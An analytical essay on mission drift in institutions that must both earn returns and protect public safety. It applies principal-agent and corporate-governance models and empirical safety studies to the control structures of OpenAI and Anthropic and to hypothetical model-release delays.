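# Mission drift in institutions that must both earn returns and protect public safety

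## Bodies with two mandates, and who holds AI assets

Some institutions have to earn money and also serve or protect the public. A development bank lends to poor regions and has to stay solvent. A charity may control a drug company. A pension fund may have instructions to consider the climate as well as its returns. Mission drift usually means that such an institution gradually puts money ahead of its public goal. AI companies have now adopted similar structures. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a trust with no financial stake has the right to elect most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

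Suppose a company's new model falls below the company's own risk thresholds, but some of the testers think it might help a novice make a biological weapon and want eight more weeks to find out. The board has to decide whether to delay the release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay cost a company of that size a fifth of its sales over those eight weeks, it would lose roughly $2 billion, not counting later sales lost from customers who moved to a rival and stayed there.

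OpenAI and Anthropic would bring different legal instructions to that meeting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit may halt a release even when the model has passed the company's thresholds, and the directors of the business must not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors must instead balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public. Would either instruction change what the board does with $2 billion at stake?

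### The legal vocabulary

A law, charter or contract can give a body a dual mandate, a duty to pursue both a financial goal and a public goal. Two kinds of rights matter in such a body. Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors or to approve and block decisions. Cash-flow rights are the claim to a company's profits and to the value of its shares. In an ordinary company, a person who buys a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the dividends, but AI companies have separated control rights from cash-flow rights.

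Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its stockholders. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained that the usual arrangements focus this duty on financial returns, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors are often paid partly in shares. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law follow a balancing rule. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

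Anthropic's 2026 filing describes balancing these interests as a requirement, while in 2023 the company described the same law as giving directors "legal latitude". Both descriptions seem right, because the law requires a balance but lets directors decide how much weight each interest gets. Two PBC boards could therefore reach opposite decisions about the eight-week delay and both comply. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

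Some companies therefore go further and put someone other than investors in charge of the board. A nonprofit-controlled company is a for-profit company controlled by a foundation, a charity or a purpose trust (a trust that serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries). The foundation or trust acts as a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose and that may put the mission above their returns.

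### What counts as drift

Suppose a lab has promised to let outside experts test every new model for a month before release. A year later, it might delete the promise from its policy, which anyone could see by comparing the old and new versions. Or it might keep the promise but give the experts two weeks, then one, then only a look at an unfinished model. Or it might shorten the tests because two years of testing found nothing that its own staff had missed.

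People call all of these drift, but here mission drift means a lasting shift of decisions away from the public goal and towards the financial one, whether or not the written goal changes. The shrinking month is the clear case. Removing the promise suggests drift but doesn't prove it, because a company can rewrite a document and go on behaving as before. Shortening tests that had stopped finding anything may be sensible.

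Written goals are a poor guide to mission drift. The wording of OpenAI's mission did not change in its 2025 restructuring, so comparing mission statements would not have revealed the dispute, which was over control. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

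Mission drift is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to new facts, because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a safety reason for what it wants to do. For example, if a rival has already released a comparable model, holding back one's own prevents less harm than it would have a month earlier. That is a real consideration, but a company that wanted the revenue would make the same argument. The direction of policy changes provides some evidence. New facts about a dangerous technology should sometimes call for more caution, so an institution that is learning from them should tighten a few of its rules even when that costs it money. A dozen revisions that all save money deserve suspicion, though they don't prove drift, since the technology may have turned out safer than people feared. Better evidence would be a statement, dated before the pressure arrived, of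 which findings would change the policy.

### Why only binding conflicts test a mandate

A binding conflict is a decision in which a body must give up some safety or some money to get more of the other. Most decisions don't involve such a conflict. Anthropic argued in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions, because safety research needs frontier models and commercial success helps pay for them. It did not expect its trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trust for extreme events, when a company might otherwise prioritize being first to market over checking a model for catastrophic risks.

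If that is right, almost nothing a lab does in a normal week is useful evidence about its mandate. A lab that stops its chatbot from helping with fraud pleases its customers and its lawyers, and a company with no public goal would do the same. An action can distinguish a committed company from a purely commercial one only if the two would have acted differently. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last in the harder case, when it is in "stark tension with profit."

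A long stretch without accidents is weak evidence that an institution has not drifted. Suppose a careless lab has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful lab has a 0.1 percent chance. The careless lab would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 99 percent for the careful lab. An observer who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind would, after ten quiet years, put the chance that it was the careful one at only about 52 percent. Taken alone, ten quiet years rule out only annual risks above roughly 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The lab may also have had enough money during those years that it never had to choose between safety and returns. A single disaster doesn't prove drift either, because careful institutions also have accidents.

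Specific, dated decisions would help as evidence if outsiders could learn what the decision-makers knew, what they chose, and what they would have given up by taking the safer option. Such cases are scarce, and companies have considerable influence over which ones become public. A lab has good reason to announce that it delayed a model, but very little reason to announce that it released one over its testers' objections.

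### Who holds AI assets

The OpenAI Foundation has both governance rights and a financial stake in OpenAI's business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace any of them at any time. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation also held 26 percent of the equity, then worth about $130 billion. It also held a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the equity but appoints no directors.

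At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in the company, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes the figure to the Foundation's latest tax filing. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. If its holding lost 1 percent of its value, the loss would be about forty times that amount. Its giving has grown since then, and TMTPost reports $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to December 2026.

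A delay that hurt OpenAI's share price would therefore shrink the assets of the OpenAI Foundation, the body that is supposed to be willing to order one. OpenAI presents this link as a strength that aligns long-term incentives. One can also read it as giving the Foundation an investor's reasons to prefer release. Those reasons look more respectable than usual because the money funds work on curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI, and a lower share price would leave less for that work. The Foundation could loosen the link by selling shares. In an opinion article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that a special class of share would preserve the Foundation's control of the board even if it sold its whole 26 percent stake.

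Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has control rights but no cash-flow rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the Trust's single share pays nothing and lets it elect four of the seven directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money from a delay. It is less clear whether they could hold out against people who would. Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to choose the other three directors, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The Trust's right to elect directors also has little effect when the Trust doesn't use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that in early October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats was still empty after a resignation in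 May. The Trust's appointees therefore made up three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

By contrast, Anthropic's largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, own 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Amazon's stake is worth about $219 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders can also have influence without votes. Zinner points out that several suppliers who own shares also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing, but adds that the contracts' existence does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

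Pension funds and sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds) can now buy Anthropic shares on the stock exchange. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Buyers received Class A shares, which have one vote each and together can never exceed 49.9 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A fund that dislikes a safety decision can complain, vote in the minority or sell. If it sells, another investor buys the shares, and Anthropic keeps the money it raised in the offering.

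| Holder | Control rights | Cash-flow rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all directors of OpenAI Group | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant; about $167 billion in all at the end of 2025 | OpenAI; EconoTimes |
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | Appoints no directors | About 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's employees and other investors | Appoint no directors | 47% in October 2025 | OpenAI |
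| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | None | Zinner |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None from the special share; about 240 million ordinary shares each | Lichtenberg |
| Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | No general vote | 14.6% and 13.4% | Zinner |
| Pension, sovereign and other funds holding Anthropic's listed shares | A part of the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | In proportion to their shares | Lichtenberg |

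### Why compare labs with banks, funds and foundations

These arrangements are too young to have much of a record. OpenAI's dates from October 2025, and Anthropic's Trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026. Older institutions have had to choose between conflicting goals for much longer. Development banks are publicly owned lenders or investors meant to promote development while protecting their own finances, and the same managers are responsible for both goals. Pension and sovereign funds often work under an ESG mandate, which tells them to consider environmental, social and governance matters as well as returns, and their votes and holdings can be traced. Nonprofit-controlled companies in other industries are the closest to the labs in legal form.

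None of them closely resembles a lab in what can go wrong. A development bank sees loans fail every year and can learn from them, while a lab may see no catastrophe until the one it most needs to prevent. Until then, there is little evidence except test results and the opinions of experts, who disagree. The harm would also fall mostly on people with no connection to the company. Anthropic itself argued in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what a company does to them, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with.

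All of this probably makes a safety mandate harder to keep than a lending target. If so, a bank that neglected its public goal even though outsiders could count the loans is a serious warning for the labs, while a foundation that stayed faithful to its purpose in a business with few dangers is only mildly reassuring.

AI labs may be less prone to mission drift than microfinance lenders in one respect. People who join a lab partly because they fear a catastrophe may work harder to prevent one than a loan officer works to reach poor borrowers. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. But each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, 2026, so the remaining 20 percent would still be worth more than $4 billion.

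## What economic models predict when returns and safety compete

A manager who wants to prevent a catastrophe may still do less to prevent one when commercial work starts to pay better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model of an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Paying for a measurable task makes the employee put more effort into it and less into the others. Their main example is a teacher who gets a bonus for students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not creative thinking, so the teacher spends less time on creative thinking.

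Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work because they like it, whereas economists had usually assumed that employees do nothing without incentive pay. A teacher on a flat salary still teaches some creative thinking without being paid extra for it, and the school can lose that effort if it offers a bonus for something else.

### Rewarding returns when nobody can measure safety

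Suppose a lab manager puts effort a into returns and effort s into safety. The company pays r for each unit of a. Nobody can measure s, but the manager cares about safety and values each unit of it at 1. The effort costs the manager

(a² + s²)/2 + 0.5as.

The last term makes the two tasks compete, because more effort on one makes an extra unit of the other more tiring. The manager chooses a and s to maximize ra + s minus the cost. At the best choice, an extra unit of either kind of effort adds as much to ra + s as it does to the cost, so r = a + 0.5s and 1 = s + 0.5a. Solving these gives s = (1 − 0.5r)/0.75.

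| Reward for returns (r) | Effort on returns (a) | Effort on safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Safety effort falls from 1 to 0, although the manager values safety as much as before and the written mandate has not changed. To keep safety effort at 1 when r is 2, the company would need a manager who valued safety at 1.75 instead of 1.

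Much depends on the sign of the last term. If safety work made commercial work easier, the term would be −0.5as, and safety effort would rise with r, from 2 when r is 1 to about 2.67 when r is 2. Anthropic's claim that safety and commercial success rarely conflict from day to day implies that the sign is usually negative. That could be true of research that makes a model both safer and more useful but not of an eight-week delay.

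An employer could also pay for safety, but only if safety can be measured. Where it can't, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker rewards for the measurable task. Given the costs above, and ignoring the employee's dislike of risky pay, the best reward in their model is the value of a unit of returns effort minus half the value of a unit of safety effort. If safety effort is worth more than twice as much as returns effort, the company should not reward returns. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the employee can shift effort freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure.

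They suggest two further remedies. An employer can forbid a competing activity outright, which is often easier than limiting it. They think the difficulty of measuring performance explains many of the rigid rules in bureaucracies. An employer can also split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. For example, a lab could pay its sales staff on commission and its safety testers a flat salary with no shares. The release decision is harder to split, because whoever makes it is responsible for both the sales and the tests.

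Public agencies rarely pay bonuses, and their officials work partly to build a reputation that will get them promoted or hired elsewhere. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, writes that incentives are difficult there because agencies have many goals, the weights among them are unclear, and some can't be measured. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, find that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders don't know which mission an agency is pursuing. A good safety record reflects well on inspectors whose agency only inspects, but if the agency also sells a service, an observer can't easily tell whether a mediocre record means poor inspectors or good ones who spent the year selling.

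Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that agencies with several missions get less autonomy and that specialized officials have stronger incentives. This supports separating the safety regulator from the body that earns revenue. But separation moves the conflict up to whoever oversees both, and a minister who needs the revenue may still side with the body that earns it.

### The same delay under two rules

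A company can reduce its safety effort gradually, but its board must either release a model or hold it back. Suppose the eight-week delay that would cost the company $2 billion would also remove the risk of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm.

Under a balancing rule, the board gives a dollar of public harm a weight w relative to a dollar of its investors' money, so w = 1 treats the two alike. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $5 billion, and the board delays when 5w is more than 2, or w is above 0.4. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the expected harm is $2 billion, and w must exceed 1. A board with a weight of 0.8 would delay on the first estimate and release on the second. A board can therefore drift by giving public harm less weight or by accepting a lower estimate of the risk.

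Under a safety-first rule, decision-makers ignore investors' financial interests, including the $2 billion cost of delay. But if nothing else counts in favor of release, any risk above zero justifies another delay, and the company never releases anything. A workable rule therefore needs a threshold or some other way to define acceptable risk. If the threshold is 0.3 percent and the estimated risk is 0.5 percent, the board delays whether that costs $2 billion or $20 billion. Under the balancing rule, by contrast, a board facing a $20 billion cost would delay only if its weight on public harm were above 4.

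A risk limit is also vulnerable to a bad estimate. If the testers report 0.2 percent when the risk is really 0.5 percent, the model passes without anyone having to make a financial argument for release. The testers don't have to lie, because an estimate of a rare disaster depends on dozens of assumptions, and a person who hopes for a low figure can choose the more optimistic assumption each time and defend every choice. The results won't expose the error either. If every release carried a 0.5 percent risk, about 600 releases would have to pass without a catastrophe before an observer could reject that figure at the 95 percent confidence level.

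So a safety-first rule with a threshold shifts commercial pressure onto the people who estimate the risk. Who employs them, and whether they own shares, may matter as much as the rule.

### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) consider shareholders who would give up some profit to avoid harming others. These shareholders' companies might do the harm anyway, because market pressure pushes companies to drop social goals that their shareholders value. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

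In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. The clean option earns $50 less but prevents $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for it if the weight they give that damage exceeds 50/60, or 5/6. The same calculation gives the weight of 2/5, or 0.4, for the $2 billion delay.

Suppose every shareholder has a weight of 0.9. They would all vote for clean, and the company is worth $100 because investors expect it to stay clean. Then a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. The bidder also says that once it owns more than half the shares, it will force out the remaining holders at a price that values the company at $110.

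If the bid fails, a shareholder who owned 1 percent has sold for $1.20 and can buy the same stake back for $1.00. If it succeeds, selling brings $1.20 and holding out brings $1.10. Selling pays more either way, and because one small holder almost never decides the outcome, the seller feels little responsibility for it. So all the shareholders sell, even though every one of them would have voted against the sale. The bidder gains $30, the old shareholders gain $20, and other people suffer $60 of damage, for a net loss of $10.

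Nobody has a matching reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. The buyer would pay at least $150 for a company worth $100 once clean, and so lose at least $50 to stop damage that someone else was causing. Everyone who cares about the damage would prefer that another person take that loss.

This asymmetry depends on Hart and Zingales's assumptions that people count damage only when they feel responsible for it, and that they get no lasting satisfaction from preventing it. They cite an experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call, which suggests that people avoid moral choices when they can. If shareholders instead asked what would happen if everyone sold, the bid would fail, because a shareholder with a weight of 0.9 would count $54 of damage against the $20 gain and refuse. Hart and Zingales accept this, but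 point out that people who reasoned that way would also never free-ride or sell an overpriced car.

Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of takeover is largely out of date. Delaware law now makes it very hard for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and companies use "poison pills", which in effect make the bidder win a vote first. A hostile takeover would be even harder at OpenAI or Anthropic, where buying up the outside investors' shares would not give the bidder control of the board. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists because boards and fund managers believe the law requires them to maximize share value, a belief the two consider wrong. This kind of drift needs no bidder, and the *Harvard Law Review* has applied the idea to AI labs.

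A founder who wants to keep a company clean can't write a charter that covers every future decision. Hart and Zingales doubt that a mission statement, or the similar duties of a benefit corporation, would do much, because courts rarely second-guess a board that hasn't enriched itself. The founder could instead install like-minded directors who choose their own successors. They argue that this works well in charitable foundations, where most decisions are about who should get the money, but that in a company it also protects incompetent managers. They find it interesting to combine the two by giving a charitable foundation a large block of a company's shares, as at Carlsberg, but they put most of their hope in shareholder votes. Voting works equally well for making a company cleaner or dirtier, and a shareholder whose vote might be decisive has to take responsibility for the result.

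Competition can make shareholders more willing to choose clean production by reducing the profit they give up. Suppose the company makes 25 units, at $8 each if clean and $6 if dirty, so that being clean costs it an extra $50. If rivals push the price down to $7, a clean company would lose money and close, while a dirty one would earn only $25. A weight of 0.42 is then enough for shareholders to choose clean. But choosing clean here means shutting the company, and Hart and Zingales admit that managers and workers might fight for its survival. They also raise, but don't resolve, the case of a dirty rival that would take over the market and perhaps do more damage. This may be the usual case for an AI lab. If a rival's release would create three-fifths of the 0.5 percent risk anyway, the delay prevents only 0.2 percentage points, and the weight a board needs rises from 0.4 to 1.

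### Why a ban on distributing profits might help

A nonprofit may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this ban helps when buyers or donors can't check what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, still describes his account as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

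Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder sells a product, collects the price, and only then decides how good to make it. The customer can't prove poor quality in court. In a for-profit firm, the founder keeps every dollar saved by lowering quality, while in a nonprofit the founder can spend the savings only on perks such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

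In a simple example, producing quality q costs q²/2 dollars, and the guilt or lost reputation from each unit of missing quality is as bad for the founder as losing $1. A for-profit founder raises quality until the next unit costs $1, so q = 1. If a nonprofit founder can take profits only as perks, and values a dollar of perks at 50 cents, they raise quality until the next unit costs $2, so q = 2. Without the guilt and lost reputation, both founders would choose q = 0, so the ban on distributing profits raises quality only if the founder already has a reason to care about it.

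Glaeser and Shleifer note that the ban also fails as a commitment if the founder can collect the revenue, convert the firm to a for-profit, and keep the profits. In the example, unrestricted conversion makes a saved dollar worth a full dollar to the founder again, and quality falls back to 1.

Conversion becomes more tempting as a nonprofit's profit grows. If customers will pay 2 more for each extra unit of quality they expect, the promise of higher quality is worth 1.5 to the founder, while the ban on distributing profit costs the founder half the firm's profit. The founder should therefore accept the ban if the nonprofit would earn 2, but not if it would earn 30. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's first restructuring plan fits that pattern. American hospitals fit it less well, since a significant number of nonprofit hospitals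 converted when insurers reduced their revenue. Glaeser and Shleifer attribute this to poorer hospitals having less to spend on the doctors whom the nonprofit form had protected.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a ban on distributing profits weakens the incentive to pursue them because perks are a poor substitute for cash. But if the directors of a foundation with a large stake in a company want money for grants as badly as a shareholder wants a dividend, the ban hardly weakens their incentive. Glaeser and Shleifer recommend boards of donors, or of people with no interest in perks, but such people might care most about the grants.

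*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a critique of Hansmann in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract failure explains nonprofits that serve donors but not those that serve customers. People who might be killed in an AI-assisted attack are usually neither donors nor customers, and a founder in the model gains nothing by using the ban to reassure people who don't pay.

### Mixed missions, and Jensen's objection

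A company with a single goal will sometimes pursue it when it shouldn't. In *Profit with purpose?* (2017), Besley and Ghatak study firms with flexible missions, whose managers decide when to put profit first and when to put the social purpose first. They argue that when nobody can measure the social benefit, such a firm can balance profit and purpose by choosing managers who care about the purpose.

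Whether a mixed mission works depends on how likely the firm is to have picked a manager who cares about the public. Suppose a release has a 90 percent chance of being harmless, with a gain of 1, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, with a loss of 20. Holding back yields 0. A firm that always releases averages −1.1, so it would do better never to release. A firm with a mixed mission lets the manager decide after seeing whether the release is dangerous. A manager who cares about the public holds back only in the dangerous case, while a selfish one always releases. This firm does better than either fixed policy if the chance that its manager cares is above 55 percent. If the loss is 200, that chance must be above 95.5 percent. A mixed mission therefore looks good when the possible harm is moderate, but when the harm is very large, it requires more confidence in a few people's characters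 than a hiring committee can reasonably have.

The economist Michael Jensen argues in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximize two things at once, so purposeful management needs a single objective. Without one, managers are accountable for neither goal, because they can blame poor profits on the mission and neglect of the mission on the need for profits.

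I take the logical half of this to be correct but narrow.

A board that counts a dollar of public harm as a loss of 80 cents to its investors has one objective with two parts, and anyone who knows the weight can check its decisions. Jensen's complaint applies to a balancing rule that lets directors choose the weight and keep it private, as the law on public benefit corporations does. A risk threshold also answers the complaint, as long as someone outside the company can check the risk estimate.

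Jensen also argues that pursuing market value as the single objective maximizes social welfare when there are no monopolies and no externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction. A catastrophe that kills bystanders is an extreme externality. In *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, Freeman, Wicks and Parmar reply to two later defenders of the single objective and call their position a narrow ideology. That criticism may be fair, but a board couldn't use it to prove that it kept its promise.

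Letting shareholders vote on social goals is a more practical reply. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that a vote would ease the worry about self-interested managers, because shareholders would have agreed to the social goal. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders disagree enough about social goals, maximizing market value might still be the best compromise. A vote also makes managers answer to shareholders, but most of the people at risk own no shares.

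### Predictions, and the assumptions that catastrophic risk breaks

Together these models imply several things that the records of real institutions could confirm or contradict:

- Safety effort should fall as pay depends more on returns, even when the written mandate stays the same. The fall should be steepest where the same people handle both and nobody can measure safety, which field studies of multitasking can test.
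- Safety staff who have flat pay and a separate organization should resist pressure longer than staff who also have commercial duties.
- Agencies with one clear mission should pursue it better than agencies with several, and agencies whose priorities outsiders can't see should do worst.
- Drift should be slower where a buyer can't get control without a shareholder vote or the consent of a mission guardian.
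- A ban on distributing profits should slow drift while conversion is difficult. Attempts to convert should become more common as the profits at stake grow.
- Where the mission is flexible, a change of leaders should alter decisions more than a change of wording.
- Where a risk threshold decides, pressure should show up in the estimates. They should cluster just below the threshold and fall shortly before release, especially when a delay would be expensive.

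Catastrophic risk undermines some of the assumptions behind this list. Dewatripont and colleagues' analysis depends on outsiders learning from results, as does the reputation mechanism in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Catastrophes are too rare for outsiders to learn much from them, and the managers of a careless institution may have retired with their reputations intact before one happens.

Owners can also lose no more than their investment. If a company is worth $100 billion, a 0.5 percent risk of a $1,000 billion catastrophe costs its owners at most $0.5 billion in expectation. Purely selfish owners would refuse to spend $2 billion on a delay, even though it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Hart and Zingales also treat the damage as a known amount. Experts on AI risk may disagree by a factor of ten. If the true risk were 0.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the weight needed to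 justify the delay would rise from 0.4 to 4.

An engineered pandemic could kill the shareholders and directors of the company that helped to cause it, whereas Hart and Zingales assume that the damage falls on other people. This difference should slow drift, because even selfish shareholders and directors, if they believe the risk estimate, have a reason for caution that the owners of a polluting factory may lack.

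## Experiments and statistical studies of safety under financial pressure

The multitask model predicts that workers paid for only one part of a job will neglect the rest. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, tested this with 710 community health workers in Haripur, a district of Pakistan. Each worker is supposed to visit every household in her area once a month to examine pregnant women and children and ask about symptoms of tuberculosis. She earns a flat salary, and her managers don't monitor her visits.

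Khan randomly assigned the workers to groups. One group could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 2.9 percent of their monthly salary. A second group attended three monthly sessions where they watched a video about the program's mission of leaving no mother or child without basic care, and discussed what it meant for their work. A third group got both. Of the remaining workers, some took only the skills refresher that came with the mission sessions, and the rest carried on as before. The refresher alone had no significant effect on visits. Every month, surveyors asked ten random households in each worker's area whether she had visited and what she had done.

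| Group | Households visited | Visited households screened for tuberculosis | All households visited and screened (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.3% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bonus | 45.0% | 36.0% | 16.2% |
| Mission training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 16.8% |
| Both | 42.4% | 40.5% | 17.2% |

Khan's conclusion that the bonus raised visits at the cost of the other tasks seems too strong. Workers on the bonus visited more households and screened the same share of them, so they screened more families in total (the last column multiplies the two before it). They also worked about 15 minutes longer each day, so the extra visits didn't have to take time from other duties. A worker has to visit a family before she can screen anyone, so the paid task helped with the unpaid one, whereas selling an AI model doesn't bring a lab any closer to testing it.

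Workers who got both the bonus and the training visited fewer households than workers with the bonus alone, but did more in each. They gave up part of their bonus to do unpaid work. A sense of mission can apparently keep influencing workers for three months despite a small bonus.

### Nursing homes, factories and reactors under new owners

Researchers cannot randomly assign owners to nursing homes or reactors, so those who study safety itself compare companies before and after a sale, or in richer and poorer years.

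Private equity (PE) firms buy companies mostly with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Their fund managers typically keep a fifth of the profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 US nursing homes that PE firms bought in 128 deals, using the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. It compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so it measured the effect of a stronger profit incentive on businesses that already had one.

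In a simple before-and-after comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent, after private equity (PE) firms bought nursing homes. But the homes also took in healthier patients after the sale, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how much nearer or farther the closest PE-owned home was than the closest other home. Patients usually choose a nearby home, and those who lived closer to a PE home were about as old and as ill as the rest. Of the half who lived relatively close to one, 24 percent went to a PE home, compared with 4 percent of the other half, a difference of 20 percentage points, or 0.2. If the closer half had a death rate 0.4 points higher, going to a PE home would have raised the risk of death by 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2 points. The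 full calculation, which also adjusts for differences between homes and local markets, gives about 2 points, or 11 percent of the average death rate. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

After a sale, the nursing assistants who wash, move and feed patients worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the medical care, and deaths rose 8 percent among the sickest patients, compared with 14 percent among the others. Interest payments rose by more than 200 percent.

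A family would have had trouble noticing any of this. One in six of these patients died within the period anyway, so no single death looked suspicious. Medicare pays a daily rate that doesn't depend on quality, and earlier research found that patients respond weakly, if at all, to the government's quality ratings. The decline in quality was concentrated in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. But private equity firms tended to buy larger, urban homes with lower ratings, so the result may not apply to other homes.

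The same type of owner seems to have made other workplaces safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed workplaces before and after private equity firms bought the publicly traded companies that owned them. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and the decline lasted. The companies also committed fewer violations of federal safety rules. They cut jobs mostly in low-risk workplaces, so the loss of dangerous jobs probably does not explain the drop in injuries.

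The findings may differ because the new owners replaced different kinds of owner. In an earlier draft, Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell only when the company had been listed on the stock market, and they linked the fall to relief from pressure for short-term results. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found that safety in American coal mines got worse when a listed company took over a mine from a private owner, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where the previous owner had strong local ties. Safety may therefore improve when a PE firm buys a listed company but get worse when it buys from an owner with strong local ties.

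Another explanation is that employers lose money when workers are injured but often don't when patients are neglected. Cohn and colleagues found that private equity firms were more likely to later take a company public if its injuries had fallen more, which suggests that the new owners profited from safety.

An accident at a nuclear plant more clearly costs the owner money. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. Safety at the sold reactors was no worse and may have improved, even as they produced more electricity. They had fewer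 malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

Hausman attributes the result to the cost of an outage. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs its owner $960,000 in revenue, and an unsafe reactor spends more days shut down. Part of that cost exists only because a regulator can close the plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant whose owner expects to close it soon and so has little future revenue to protect.

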